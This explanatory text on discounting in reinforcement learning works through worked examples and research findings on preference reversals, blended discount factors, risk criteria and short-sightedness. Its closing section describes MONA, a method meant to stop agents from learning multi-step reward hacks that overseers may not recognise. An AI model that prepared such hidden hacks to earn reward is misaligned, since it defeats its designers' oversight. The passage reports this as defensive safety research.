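Lattimore and Hutter's theorem applies to the weights an agent finally acts on. If an agent combines several value estimates before it chooses, those weights may differ from the ones behind any single estimate. The agent can then be inconsistent even though it would keep to its plans if it used any one estimate alone. Averaging estimates with different discount factors has this effect, and researchers have built such agents on purpose. Penalising risk, or sharing control between habit and planning, can also make an agent inconsistent without any unusual discounting.

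### Averaging two exponential estimates

Suppose an agent computes two values for every option, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.5, and chooses the option with the higher average. It can take a reward of 10 or wait one step longer for a reward of 13. Each table cell gives the value of the 10 and then that of the 13.

| Steps until the 10 | With γ = 0.9 | With γ = 0.5 | Average | Agent prefers |
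|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.49, 4.08 | 0.010, 0.006 | 1.75, 2.04 | the 13 |
| 2 | 8.10, 9.48 | 2.50, 1.63 | 5.30, 5.55 | the 13 |
| 1 | 9.00, 10.53 | 5.00, 3.25 | 7.00, 6.89 | the 10 |
| 0 | 10, 11.7 | 10, 6.5 | 10, 9.1 | the 10 |

With γ = 0.9, the estimated value of the 13 is always higher than that of the 10, because waiting one step reduces a reward's value by a tenth and the 13 is 30% larger. With γ = 0.5, the 10 always has the higher estimated value. The agent uses the average of the two estimates, so it plans to take the 13 as long as the 10 is at least two steps away, and prefers the 10 from then on.

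Each estimate affects the average in proportion to the size of its values. At ten steps, the values computed with γ = 0.5 have shrunk to a hundredth or less, so the values computed with γ = 0.9 determine the choice. As the rewards come closer, the γ = 0.5 values grow much faster and begin to affect the choice. If each estimate instead counted as one vote for the option it ranks higher, the tally would be the same at every distance (here, a tie), and no reversal could occur.

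The averaging agent gives a reward t steps away the weight (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2. This weight depends only on delay and is not exponential, so by Strotz's result the agent cannot be consistent. The first step of delay removes 30% of a reward's weight, while the eleventh removes about 10% of what remains. In any average of exponentials with different factors, the fraction of the weight that survives one more step starts at the average factor and rises towards the largest.

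### A hyperbola as an average of exponentials

With infinitely many exponential estimates in the right proportions, the average becomes exactly hyperbolic:

1/(1 + κt) = ∫₀¹ γ^t · w(γ) dγ, where w(γ) = (1/κ) · γ^(1/κ − 1).

Combining the powers of γ turns the integrand into (1/κ) · γ^(t + 1/κ − 1). Its integral from 0 to 1 is (1/κ)/(t + 1/κ), which equals 1/(1 + κt). At t = 0 the integral is 1, so the weights w(γ) add up to 1 and the integral is a weighted average of γ^t.

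Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, derive these weights from Sozou's model of unknown risk. In that model, discounting is hyperbolic if the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate λ have the density (1/κ) · e^(−λ/κ). Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns the average over hazard rates into an average over discount factors, with weights w(γ). Other beliefs about the hazard rate give different weights and therefore different discount functions.

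A smaller κ puts more weight on factors close to 1. With κ = 1, all factors between 0 and 1 have equal weight. With κ = 0.2, the value used in the earlier money examples, half the weight lies on factors above 0.87, and with κ = 0.05, half lies above 0.97.

The identity matters for learning programs because most of them rely on a shortcut that only works for exponential discounting. In *temporal-difference learning*, the program adjusts its estimate of a state's value towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state, without waiting for the remaining rewards. Hyperbolic discounting has no single factor to use as γ, because the discount for one more step of delay depends on how far away the reward is. But a value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the weights that blend discount functions also blend value functions. A program can therefore learn many exponential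 values by temporal-difference learning and average them with those weights when it chooses.

### Many small learners with different factors

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed that animals might discount hyperbolically for this reason. Their simulated animal consists of many small learners called µAgents (micro-agents). Each has its own estimate of the state of the world, its own table of values, and its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each corrects its table using its own prediction error, the gap between the value it predicted and what it then found. To choose an action, the simulated animal adds up the µAgents' values for each option, with equal weight, and picks an option with probability proportional to its total.

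Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the agent on a version of a task that Mazur had devised for pigeons. The agent chooses between two levers, one bringing a reward R₁ after a delay D₁ and the other a reward R₂ after a delay D₂. The experimenter holds the rewards and D₁ fixed and adjusts D₂ until the agent chooses both levers equally often over 300 trials. For a hyperbolic discounter, the two options are then worth the same, which means that

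D₂ = (R₂/R₁) · D₁ + (R₂/R₁ − 1)/κ.

For a hyperbolic discounter, the adjusted delay rises with D₁ at a slope equal to the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller. For an exponential discounter, the slope is always 1, because the extra wait it will accept does not depend on how distant both rewards are. The simulated agent's slope matched the reward ratio, although every micro-agent in it discounted exponentially. With κ = 1 and one reward twice the other, a hyperbolic discounter would wait up to one extra step for the larger reward if the smaller one were immediate, but up to 11 extra steps if the smaller one were ten steps away.

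With 200 micro-agents, a hyperbola fitted the measured discounting with an R² of 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). The fit improved with more micro-agents, but as few as ten gave qualitatively the same results. A population discounted more slowly when more of its micro-agents had high discount factors, and faster when more had low ones. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that such differences might explain why smokers and problem gamblers discount more steeply than other people.

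Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that only micro-agents with separate value tables discounted hyperbolically in both of two test worlds. In the first world, the agent waits in one state for ten steps. The second divides the same wait into ten states of one step each. A single learner that applies the hyperbolic formula directly in its updates, with κ = 1, discounts the reward to 1/11, or 0.09, in the first world. In the second, each of the ten updates halves the value, which leaves 0.001. Replacing γ with a hyperbola in the usual update therefore produces exponential discounting whenever states last one step. Micro-agents with different factors but one shared table also discounted exponentially in the second world, because averaging after every step multiplies the value by the average factor each time.

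In the lever task the agent makes one choice and then waits, so it can never abandon a plan. The result still implies inconsistency, because the agent is time-invariant in Halevy's sense, since it weights its micro-agents equally on every trial, but not stationary. Kurth-Nelson and Redish aimed to explain animal choices and dopamine neuron signals, and did not ask whether hyperbolic values help an agent earn more reward.

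### The same idea in a deep network

Fedus and colleagues modified Rainbow, a strong program for learning Atari video games that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each joystick action. Their network computes one shared description of the game's state and passes it to several small output layers, each estimating values for a different γ. The program then replaces the integral with a sum over these factors and plays the action with the highest blended value.

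The sum must stop at some largest factor γ_max, because learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. Stopping there multiplies the weight of a reward t steps away, relative to an immediate reward, by γ_max^t. With γ_max = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away gets about 37% of its hyperbolic weight. The blend is therefore close to hyperbolic over short and medium delays and nearly exponential over longer ones.

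The first test used Pathworld, a simple environment in which the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path number i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. For each test episode, the environment draws a hidden per-step risk of dying from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. On average, path i is therefore worth i/(1 + 0.05·i²), which is highest for paths 4 and 5, at 2.22 each.

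The agent trained without any risk but with the matching hyperbolic discount estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single exponential factor had errors between 0.566 and 2.809, but one with γ = 0.975 still ranked the best path first. It valued path 4 too highly, at 2.67, and would have valued a path with i = 10 at 0.80 instead of 1.67, so it would have chosen badly only if offered a different set of paths.

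Fedus and colleagues also tested the hyperbolic agent with the wrong κ. Its error rose to 0.493 when κ was twice the true value and to 0.814 when κ was half the true value, so a hyperbolic agent with the wrong κ could do worse than the best single exponential. When the risk came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975. Blending seems to help most when the designer already knows how the risk varies.

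The second test used 19 randomly selected Atari games, with three training runs per game. The hyperbolic agent, Hyper-Rainbow, scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of them. Unlike Rainbow, it learned values over many horizons and acted on a hyperbolic blend of them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same set of values but chooses its actions using a single fixed γ. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant.

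They therefore credited the improvement to learning many horizons at once. Predicting rewards over both short and long horizons is an *auxiliary task*, extra work that helps a network learn a more useful shared description of the game. Adding it to C51, a simpler agent, raised scores in 9 of 10 games. It combined poorly with Rainbow's prioritised replay, which revisits surprising experiences more often and made results worse in 4 of the 10 games. The experiment gives no evidence that hyperbolic choice helps, though with 19 games and three runs each, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Fedus and colleagues were not surprised, because Atari games contain little of the unknown risk that would justify hyperbolic discounting.

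### A clock that restarts at every step

In an Atari game, which has thousands of decisions rather than Pathworld's one, the blended agent's stationary policy recomputes the blend at each step as if the present were time 0. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, describe this as maximising a local objective that "resets at every time step". The resulting behaviour need not be optimal under any single fixed objective. They credit the observation to Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl.

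Suppose the two-estimate agent can take 5.4 now or enter a corridor. After two steps, the corridor leads to a fork, where the agent can take 10 at once or 13 one step later.

| Plan | Value at the start, averaging γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Take the 5.4 | 5.40 |
| Enter, then take the 10 | 5.30 |
| Enter, then take the 13 | 5.55 |

At the start, the best plan is to enter and take the 13. At the fork, however, the agent values the 13 at only 9.1, so it takes the 10. It has behaved as a naive agent and followed the plan that was worst of the three by its weights at the start.

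The usual way of training the estimates makes the error larger. The proof that value functions blend correctly assumes that they all describe the same policy. Fedus and colleagues train theirs with Q-learning, which normally computes each estimate as if the agent will go on to take the best action by that estimate's own discount factor. In the corridor, the γ = 0.9 estimate would then be 9.48, based on taking the 13, while the γ = 0.5 estimate would be 2.5, based on taking the 10. Their average is 5.99, which is more than any single plan is worth. If both estimates instead described what the agent would do at the fork, the value of entering would be 5.3 and the agent would take the 5.4. It would then be a sophisticated agent, but its weights would still be inconsistent.

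Moghimi and colleagues also say that a stationary policy cannot capture preference reversals. They are comparing it with the best plan as seen from the start, which is to take the 10 at an immediate fork and the 13 at an identical fork ten steps later. A stationary policy has to make the same choice at both forks, so it can't carry out this plan, even though the blended values it acts on recommend the plan at the start. Their claim is about following that plan, so it doesn't contradict the reversal by the agent in the corridor.

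Restarting the clock also conflicts with Fedus and colleagues' reason for discounting hyperbolically, which is that the agent faces a fixed but unknown risk. Survival is evidence that this risk is low, so the agent should give more weight to the high discount factors as the episode goes on, which would keep it consistent. Moghimi and colleagues' fix shifts the weights this way with elapsed time, and it outscored the restarting version in 39 of 50 Atari games.

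### Weights that depend on the state

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) changes the blend for a different purpose, to suit an agent whose tasks change. Different tasks call for different discount factors, so a fixed factor or blend cannot suit them all. In a grid world where an agent collected 40 scattered rewards, the best factor was 0.938 when the rewards lay close together and 0.969 when they were more spread out.

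The agent keeps a separate table of values for each discount factor, and a small network sets the weights for blending these values based on the current state. Training adjusts this network so that the blended value of a state matches the next reward plus the blended value of the next state, with no discount applied. The weights therefore move towards the blend that best predicts the undiscounted total reward.

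Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each: collecting 40 scattered rewards, reaching a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava, and reaching a jackpot worth 36 points before it disappeared, with 4 more points available from small rewards nearby. Over ten runs, the agent's total stayed between 36 and 40 points per episode. It found the jackpot in every run but collected the small rewards less reliably. In the third task, the blend settled on one of the three best discount factors in only four runs, and in five others it favoured worse ones. At each change of task, the program also reset the exploration rate and set a learning rate chosen for the new task, so the agent did not have to detect the change itself.

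This method leaves the source of inconsistency in place, because the weights depend on where the agent is and not on how long it has been running. It can also add a new source. If the network puts all the weight on γ = 0.9 in the corridor and all of it on γ = 0.5 at the fork, the agent will plan to take the 13 but then take the 10, even though it discounts exponentially in both places. Swapping the two discount factors would produce a reversal towards patience.

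The design has two advantages. Each table learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, so the estimates do not assume incompatible futures. The agent would also be consistent if the blended values matched the undiscounted total everywhere, because it would then rank all plans by that total. The match cannot be exact in these experiments, because the blend gives weight to factors below 1 and some rewards are delayed. The scores do not measure how often the agent abandons its plans as a result.

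### Risk criteria that change a plan midway

An agent that does not discount can still change its plans if it ranks them by a criterion such as *mean-variance*. This criterion is a plan's average payoff minus a penalty proportional to the variance, the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. Investors use it to trade expected gains against risk.

For example, suppose an agent values a plan at its expected payoff minus 0.1 times the variance of that payoff. The game starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent receives 20 and the game ends. On tails, it can either take 5 or accept a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 2. Before the toss, the agent plans what it will do on tails.

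| Plan for tails | Mean before the coin | Variance before the coin | Value before the coin | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | 12.5 | 56.25 | 6.875 | 5 |
| Gamble | 13 | 57 | 7.3 | 6 − 1.6 = 4.4 |

The agent plans to gamble if the coin lands tails, but when it does, the agent takes the 5 instead. The plan already accounted for tails, so the reversal comes from how the variance changes once the coin has landed. Before the toss, much of the variance comes from the difference between the heads and tails payoffs. Gambling raises the average payoff after tails from 5 to 6, closer to the 20 for heads, which lowers this part of the variance from 56.25 to 49. The gamble's own risk adds 8, so the total variance rises only from 56.25 to 57, while the mean rises by 0.5. After tails, the 20 is no longer possible, and the agent considers only the gamble's own variance of 16.

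Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, trace the reversal to the fact that variance is nonlinear in the probabilities. An agent that maximises an average does not reverse its preference. Before the coin lands, the two plans differ only in what happens after tails, so the difference between their averages is half of what it will be after tails, with the same sign. This holds for average utilities as well as average payoffs, so an agent that maximises the average square root of its payoff is risk-averse but would still keep to its plan. The reversal therefore comes from how the mean-variance criterion measures risk, rather than from risk aversion itself.

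Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles, has the same property because it distorts probabilities, typically giving too much weight to unlikely extreme outcomes. Hu and Zhou describe a gambler who plans to keep playing after wins and stop after losses, but does the opposite once in the casino. Before play begins, a long winning run is unlikely and gets too much weight, which makes the plan attractive. After a few wins, the rest of the run is less unlikely, so its weight is less inflated. In their model, stronger distortion makes the inconsistency more severe.

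### A habit and a plan in the same agent

The remaining route to reversals is a combination of two decision systems, and it requires neither a mixture of discount factors nor any concern with risk. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) considers a person who chooses using both a *model-based* and a *model-free* system. The model-based system plans by working through the likely consequences of each action. The model-free system stores a single value for each action in each situation, built up from past rewards, and does not represent consequences. It makes habits possible, and it is quick but adapts slowly when goals change.

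In their example, a person on a diet comes across a biscuit tin. Eating brings a reward R_c after a short delay c, while abstaining brings a health benefit R_h after a further delay h. Both systems discount exponentially with the same γ. The planning system knows about both outcomes. The habit system has often experienced the pleasure of biscuits but never the health benefit, so its stored value for abstaining is zero. In the presence of the tin, the person acts on a weighted average that gives the planning system a weight of ω and the habit system a weight of 1 − ω:

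value of eating = ω · R_c·γ^c + (1 − ω) · R_c·γ^c = R_c·γ^c

value of abstaining = ω · R_h·γ^(c + h) + (1 − ω) · 0.

Before the person sees the tin, the habit system has nothing to respond to, so the planning system chooses alone. Story and colleagues consider the case in which the planning system is indifferent between eating and abstaining, so that R_c = R_h·γ^h. In front of the tin, abstaining is then worth only ω times as much as eating, so any influence of habit makes the person eat.

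A person who firmly intends to abstain can give in too. Suppose γ = 0.9, eating a biscuit gives a reward of 10 one step after the tin appears, and abstaining gives a health benefit of 40, ten steps after the biscuit reward would have come. When the tin appears, the planning system values eating at 9 and abstaining at 12.55, and it ranks abstaining higher at every earlier time as well. The combined value of abstaining is 10.04 when ω = 0.8, so the person abstains, but only 7.53 when ω = 0.6, so the person eats. In general, the intention fails when ω is below R_c/(R_h·γ^h), which is 0.72 here.

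The two systems disagree because they have different information. If the habit system had experienced the health benefit often enough, its stored values would approach those of the planning system, and averaging the two would change nothing. A program that combines search with stored values could have the same weakness when the stored values come from an earlier task or from experience that ended too soon. The example also assumes that the planning system does not foresee the effect of the tin. A sophisticated person would foresee it and might throw the biscuits away.

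Story and colleagues proposed this account partly because hyperbolic discounting predicts reversals that researchers have not found reliably. In one early experiment that they review, people chose on a Monday between a smaller sum on Friday and a larger one the following Monday, then chose again on Friday. Most often they switched to the smaller sum, but the first choice was hypothetical and the second was for real money. A later experiment with a similar design found the opposite pattern. Another used real money over several weeks. In that experiment, switches towards the smaller, earlier sum were no more common than switches away from it, although the same participants appeared to discount hyperbolically when they answered all the questions on one day.

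Reversals appear more readily in choices where the situation changes. People chose healthy snacks more often for the following week than to eat immediately. Women who had preferred, about a month before giving birth, to avoid spinal anaesthesia often asked for it during labour. Story and colleagues note that greater pain is enough to explain this change of mind, without hyperbolic discounting. These cases support the idea that cues and bodily states can lead people to abandon a plan, but they don't favour the two-system model over other explanations. Story and colleagues illustrate that model with equations but do not fit it to data.

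The biscuit example also stretches the definition of time inconsistency, because the preference changes when the tin appears and not only because the reward is closer. Hyperbolic discounting and habit predict different behavior when the cue is separated from the delay. A hyperbolic discounter's resolve should weaken as the biscuit comes within reach, even if the tin is out of sight. The resolve of a person governed partly by habit should weaken at the sight of the tin, and more so the more often they have eaten from it.

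## Short-sighted choice in agents trained with ordinary discounting

An agent that has fully learned its values for a single exponential discount factor never reverses its preferences, because a common delay multiplies the values of both options by the same factor. It may still choose badly, however. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is 30 steps away is worth 0.42, so the agent prefers an immediate reward of 1. Adding the same delay to both rewards doesn't change this choice, and the agent gives up nine tenths of the available reward.

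### How far ahead an exponential agent looks

A reward of 10 in n steps beats an immediate reward of 1 if 10·γ^n > 1, which means that

n < ln 10 / (−ln γ).

The table gives this limit next to the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), a common summary of how far ahead an exponential agent looks.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Delay at which a reward of 10 is worth an immediate 1 (steps) |
|---|---|---|
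| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,301 |

The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so an endless stream of rewards of 1 has the same value as that many undiscounted rewards of 1. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. For γ close to 1, a reward at the effective horizon keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward ten times as large as an immediate one is still preferred to it up to about 2.3 horizons away. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. A game-playing program that acts 15 times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of less than seven seconds.

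Short-sightedness can stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the near end costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for walking to the goal and 10 for staying, so the agent stays. With γ = 0.95, the costs are 13.1 and 20, so it walks to the goal. No discount factor below 1 prevents the problem in every case, because if the steps cost enough, staying would again have the lower discounted cost.

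A low γ also discourages exploration. Tannira and Bettencourt consider an agent that can take a safe reward at each step or try an unfamiliar option, which gives a reward of 1 every time if it is good and nothing if it is bad. One try reveals whether it is good. If the option has a 10% chance of being good, their formula implies that an agent with γ = 0.5 tries it only if the safe reward is below 0.18. The limit rises to 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and to 0.92 at γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent may therefore never discover an option that it would prefer to the safe reward.

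Raising γ does not always improve a choice. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where the agent goes left if γ is very small or very large, and right if it is in between. This happens, for example, if the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 3 after ten steps, while the right branch gives 2 after one step. The left branch gives more in total. An agent with γ = 0.4 goes left because of the immediate reward, but an agent with γ = 0.8 values the left branch at 1.32 and the right at 1.6, so it goes right. At γ = 0.99 the values are 3.71 and 1.98, and the agent goes left again.

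An exponential agent can also appear to lose patience without reversing its preferences. In another of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples, a reward grows in proportion to time and the agent discounts at a constant 5% per unit of time. The agent plans from the start to collect at time 20, when the reward's growth rate has fallen to 5%, and it does so.

### Why designers lower the discount factor

Designers usually judge an agent by its total score but train it with a γ well below 1, partly because distant rewards are noisy. If every reward includes independent noise with variance v, the noise in the discounted return has variance v/(1 − γ²). This is about 5v at γ = 0.9, 50v at 0.99 and 500v at 0.999, so the agent needs much more experience to tell which action is better. Moghimi and colleagues note that the variance of temporal-difference updates grows sharply as γ approaches 1, which makes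 training slow and unstable. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) found a similar problem when estimating one policy's value from data produced by another. At γ = 0.9999, the variance of the estimates rose rapidly with episode length, although one type of estimator was largely unaffected.

Values also take time to spread, because temporal-difference learning builds each state's estimate on the next one (*bootstrapping*). In its one-step form, the effect of a reward 100 steps away must pass back through 100 states before it can affect the first decision. In the worst case, each round of updates to every state only multiplies the largest error by γ. Reducing that error to 1% of its original size takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

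### Discounting as a regulariser

A low γ can also help an agent that has little data by acting as a *regulariser*, which keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Jiang and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a program planning with an inaccurate model of its environment may do better if it discounts more heavily. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) works out how a lower discount factor affects temporal-difference learning.

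Suppose the designer cares about a factor γₑ but trains with a lower γ. At each update, the program changes its estimate V(s) of the current state in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Multiplying this by γₑ/γ, and reducing the learning rate to compensate, gives

(γₑ/γ)·r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)·V(s).

The first three terms are an ordinary update with the factor γₑ and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, just as a penalty of λV(s)² would, with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a λ of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.49. The penalty reduces estimates that a few lucky rewards have made too high. But the program applies it only when it updates a state, so it has little effect on rarely visited states.

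*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the same change, a lower discount factor, as an assumption about the environment. Training with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 is equivalent to keeping 0.99 and assuming that each step has a 9% chance of ending all further rewards. This assumption is pessimistic if rewards are positive. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) cites theory and experiments that support this interpretation for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

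Amit and colleagues first tested the effect in small grid worlds, where a program estimated the values of a fixed policy from limited experience. They measured the average error across 1,000 randomly generated worlds, relative to the true values for γ = 0.99. With few samples, training with a lower γ reduced the error considerably. A standard penalty on the size of the program's parameters worked about as well. Both methods helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the world to another.

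Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience, with 20 runs per setting, and scored them by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 did best. With less data, lower factors generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot, which gives an effective horizon of five steps. This probably works because walking earns a reward at almost every step, so an agent that looks five steps ahead still learns to walk. Such a low factor would not help an agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task. Results varied widely between robots, and they recommend searching for the best factor in each case.

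### Continuing tasks and average reward

Some researchers object to discounting even when data are plentiful. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, consider *continuing* tasks, which have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. A policy is usually called optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose separately for every state. In large problems, though, agents rely on *function approximation*, a network or formula with too few parameters to treat every state separately. Among the policies such an agent can represent, there may be none that is best in every state.

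Suppose an agent travels endlessly around a 20-step loop and passes two places, A and B, that are ten steps apart. They look the same to its network, so the agent must act the same way in both. Going left gives a reward of 1 at A and 0 at B, while going right gives 0 at A and 2 at B.

| Policy | Value at A (γ = 0.9) | Value at B (γ = 0.9) | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
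| Always right | 0.79 | 2.28 | 0.10 |

Neither policy is better in both places, so the usual definition does not choose between them. A weighted average of the values would, but someone has to pick the weights. Giving all the weight to the starting state favours the beginning of a life that never ends. Naik and colleagues consider it more sensible to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there, but then γ drops out of the comparison. If r̄ is the policy's average reward per step, the expected reward is r̄ at every future step, and the weighted value is

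r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ).

This ranks policies by r̄, whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the average reward directly, for which several learning algorithms exist.

Ordinary algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state, which may not maximize average reward. In Naik and colleagues' example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. It takes the 1 whenever the discount factor γ is below 0.87, although taking the 2 would double its average reward if both routes return to the choice equally quickly. Every finite problem has a critical discount factor above which the best discounted policy also has the best average reward. But designers do not know this factor in advance, and training becomes less stable as γ approaches 1.

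The objection does not apply to tasks with separate episodes, where the total reward per episode ranks all policies. In continuing tasks, the discounted value from the starting state also ranks them, but Naik and colleagues reject that ranking because it neglects the agent's later rewards. Average reward has a weakness too. It gives no weight to anything that happens only once, so an agent that forever postpones a single task worth 5 has the same average reward as one that does it immediately.

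### Errors in the learned values

An agent that discounts exponentially is certain to avoid preference reversals only if its values are exact. A trained agent acts on estimated values, and errors in those estimates can make it reverse its preferences.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.7 can take a reward of 10 or wait one step longer for 13. The 13 is worth 9.1 when the 10 is available, so an agent that computes values exactly prefers the 10 at every distance. Suppose instead that the agent's network overestimates the discounted value of the 13 by 0.5 in every state. When the 10 is two steps away, the agent values it at 4.9 and the 13 at 4.96, so it plans to wait. One step later the values are 7 and 6.87, and the agent switches to the 10. The true difference between the options shrinks with distance while the error stays at 0.5, so the error changes the agent's preference only when the rewards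 are far enough away.

Incomplete bootstrapping can have the opposite effect, making an agent more impatient about distant rewards than near ones. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 starts with all its estimates at zero and faces several forks. At each fork, it chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 13 that arrives five steps later. After 20 rounds of one-step updates, only rewards within 20 steps have affected its estimates. At a fork where the rewards are 10 and 15 steps away, it correctly prefers the 13. At a fork where they are 18 and 23 steps away, it prefers the 10, because the 13 hasn't yet affected its estimates.

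These examples are calculations, not measurements of trained agents. Amit and colleagues measured how accurately a program estimated values and how well it ranked states, but not whether its choice between two rewards changed as the rewards came closer. If errors do cause a reversal, more training or a better network should remove it. Unlike an agent with hyperbolic discounting, the agent would not need to restrict its own later choices.

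### Raising or learning the discount factor

Raising γ is the simplest remedy for short-sightedness, but the results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tested several agents on robot-arm tasks that require a long series of movements before any reward. All did poorly with γ = 0.99 and improved with γ = 0.999, some much more than others.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search program while it ran. With rescaled rewards, discount factors of 0.9998 and 1 were the two most reliable for three of four problem sizes, but by a second measure, the best combination was a discount factor of 0.99 with a different reward adjustment. The paper concludes that larger discount factors help with long horizons but make learning less stable. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation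 with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a higher discount factor helped when the agent explored with a lot of random noise, while a lower one was better with little noise.

Another approach is to start with a low γ and raise it as learning progresses, so that the agent learns quickly at first and becomes more far-sighted later. According to Amit and colleagues, Prokhorov and Wunsch demonstrated the benefit of this in 1997, and OpenAI used a similar schedule for its Dota-playing program in 2018. The agent's preferences may reverse towards patience while γ is rising, but they are consistent once training ends and γ is fixed.

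A program can also learn γ by *meta-gradients*, a method that Xu, van Hasselt and Silver published in 2018. The program updates its policy with the current γ and checks the result on new experience. It then calculates whether a slightly different γ would have led to a better update, and adjusts γ accordingly. Amit and colleagues describe the gains as significant. The designer must still decide how the check should weight distant rewards.

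A single discount factor γ may be a poor compromise when only part of a task requires foresight. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a few states can make the critical factor very high for a whole problem. *AdaGamma* (2026) therefore proposes learning a separate factor γ(s) for each state. It also cites a 2024 result by Rathnam and colleagues that lowering γ everywhere regularises unevenly, because it builds in stronger assumptions about some parts of the environment than others.

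Discounting that varies between states might seem to invite reversals, as it does when Samiei and colleagues' agent blends separate value tables with weights that depend on the state. But the usual formula for state-dependent factors is

V(s) = r + γ(s)·V(s′),

and this keeps an agent consistent. Seen from s, every plan for what to do after s′ has its value multiplied by the same γ(s), so the plans keep their order. The agent may be short-sighted in some states and far-sighted in others without ever abandoning a plan.

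### Moving delayed rewards to the actions that earned them

A program can move the reward instead of changing γ. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced a method of this kind for tasks with long delays. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains that a recurrent network reads an episode step by step and learns to predict its total reward. The method then divides the predicted total among the actions according to their contributions. For example, if the prediction rises from 2 to 9 when the agent picks up a key, the agent could receive a reward of 7 at that moment, even if the door is still 50 steps away. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 7 at the door would have been discounted to 0.04 when the agent picked up the key.

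Redistributing rewards within an episode does not change the best plan for an agent that does not discount, as long as the episode's total reward stays the same; it only makes that plan easier to learn. For a short-sighted agent, it changes which plan looks best, usually in favour of the one with the highest total reward.

*RUDDER* compared its method with Q-learning, which bootstraps, and with a Monte Carlo method, which waits for the episode's actual total reward. Over 100 trials with a delay of 10 steps, the Monte Carlo method took on average about 3 times as long to learn as RUDDER, and Q-learning about 19 times as long. At a delay of 35 steps, the ratios were 13 for Monte Carlo and 100 for Q-learning. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay rose from 10 to 50 steps. Individual trials varied a lot, but the differences between the methods were much too large to be due to chance.

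Later methods simplify the division. One learns a reward for each step by requiring the step rewards to add up to the episode's total. Another, IRCR, splits the total equally among all the actions in the episode, so a useless action gets as much credit as a decisive one. It therefore needs many episodes to distinguish the actions that tend to occur in the better ones. A third, RRD, fits the total using a random selection of steps, which reduces computation but makes the estimates less accurate. All these methods can mislead the agent if they credit the wrong action.

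### Deliberate short-sightedness in MONA

Designers sometimes want an agent to be short-sighted, because far-sighted training can teach it *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless prepares a later one. A human overseer may fail to recognise such a plan and so be unable to penalise it.

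Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval sets the discount factor γ to 0. Training reinforces each action only for its own immediate reward plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It has no incentive to prepare a reward hack, because the later reward does not count towards the earlier action.

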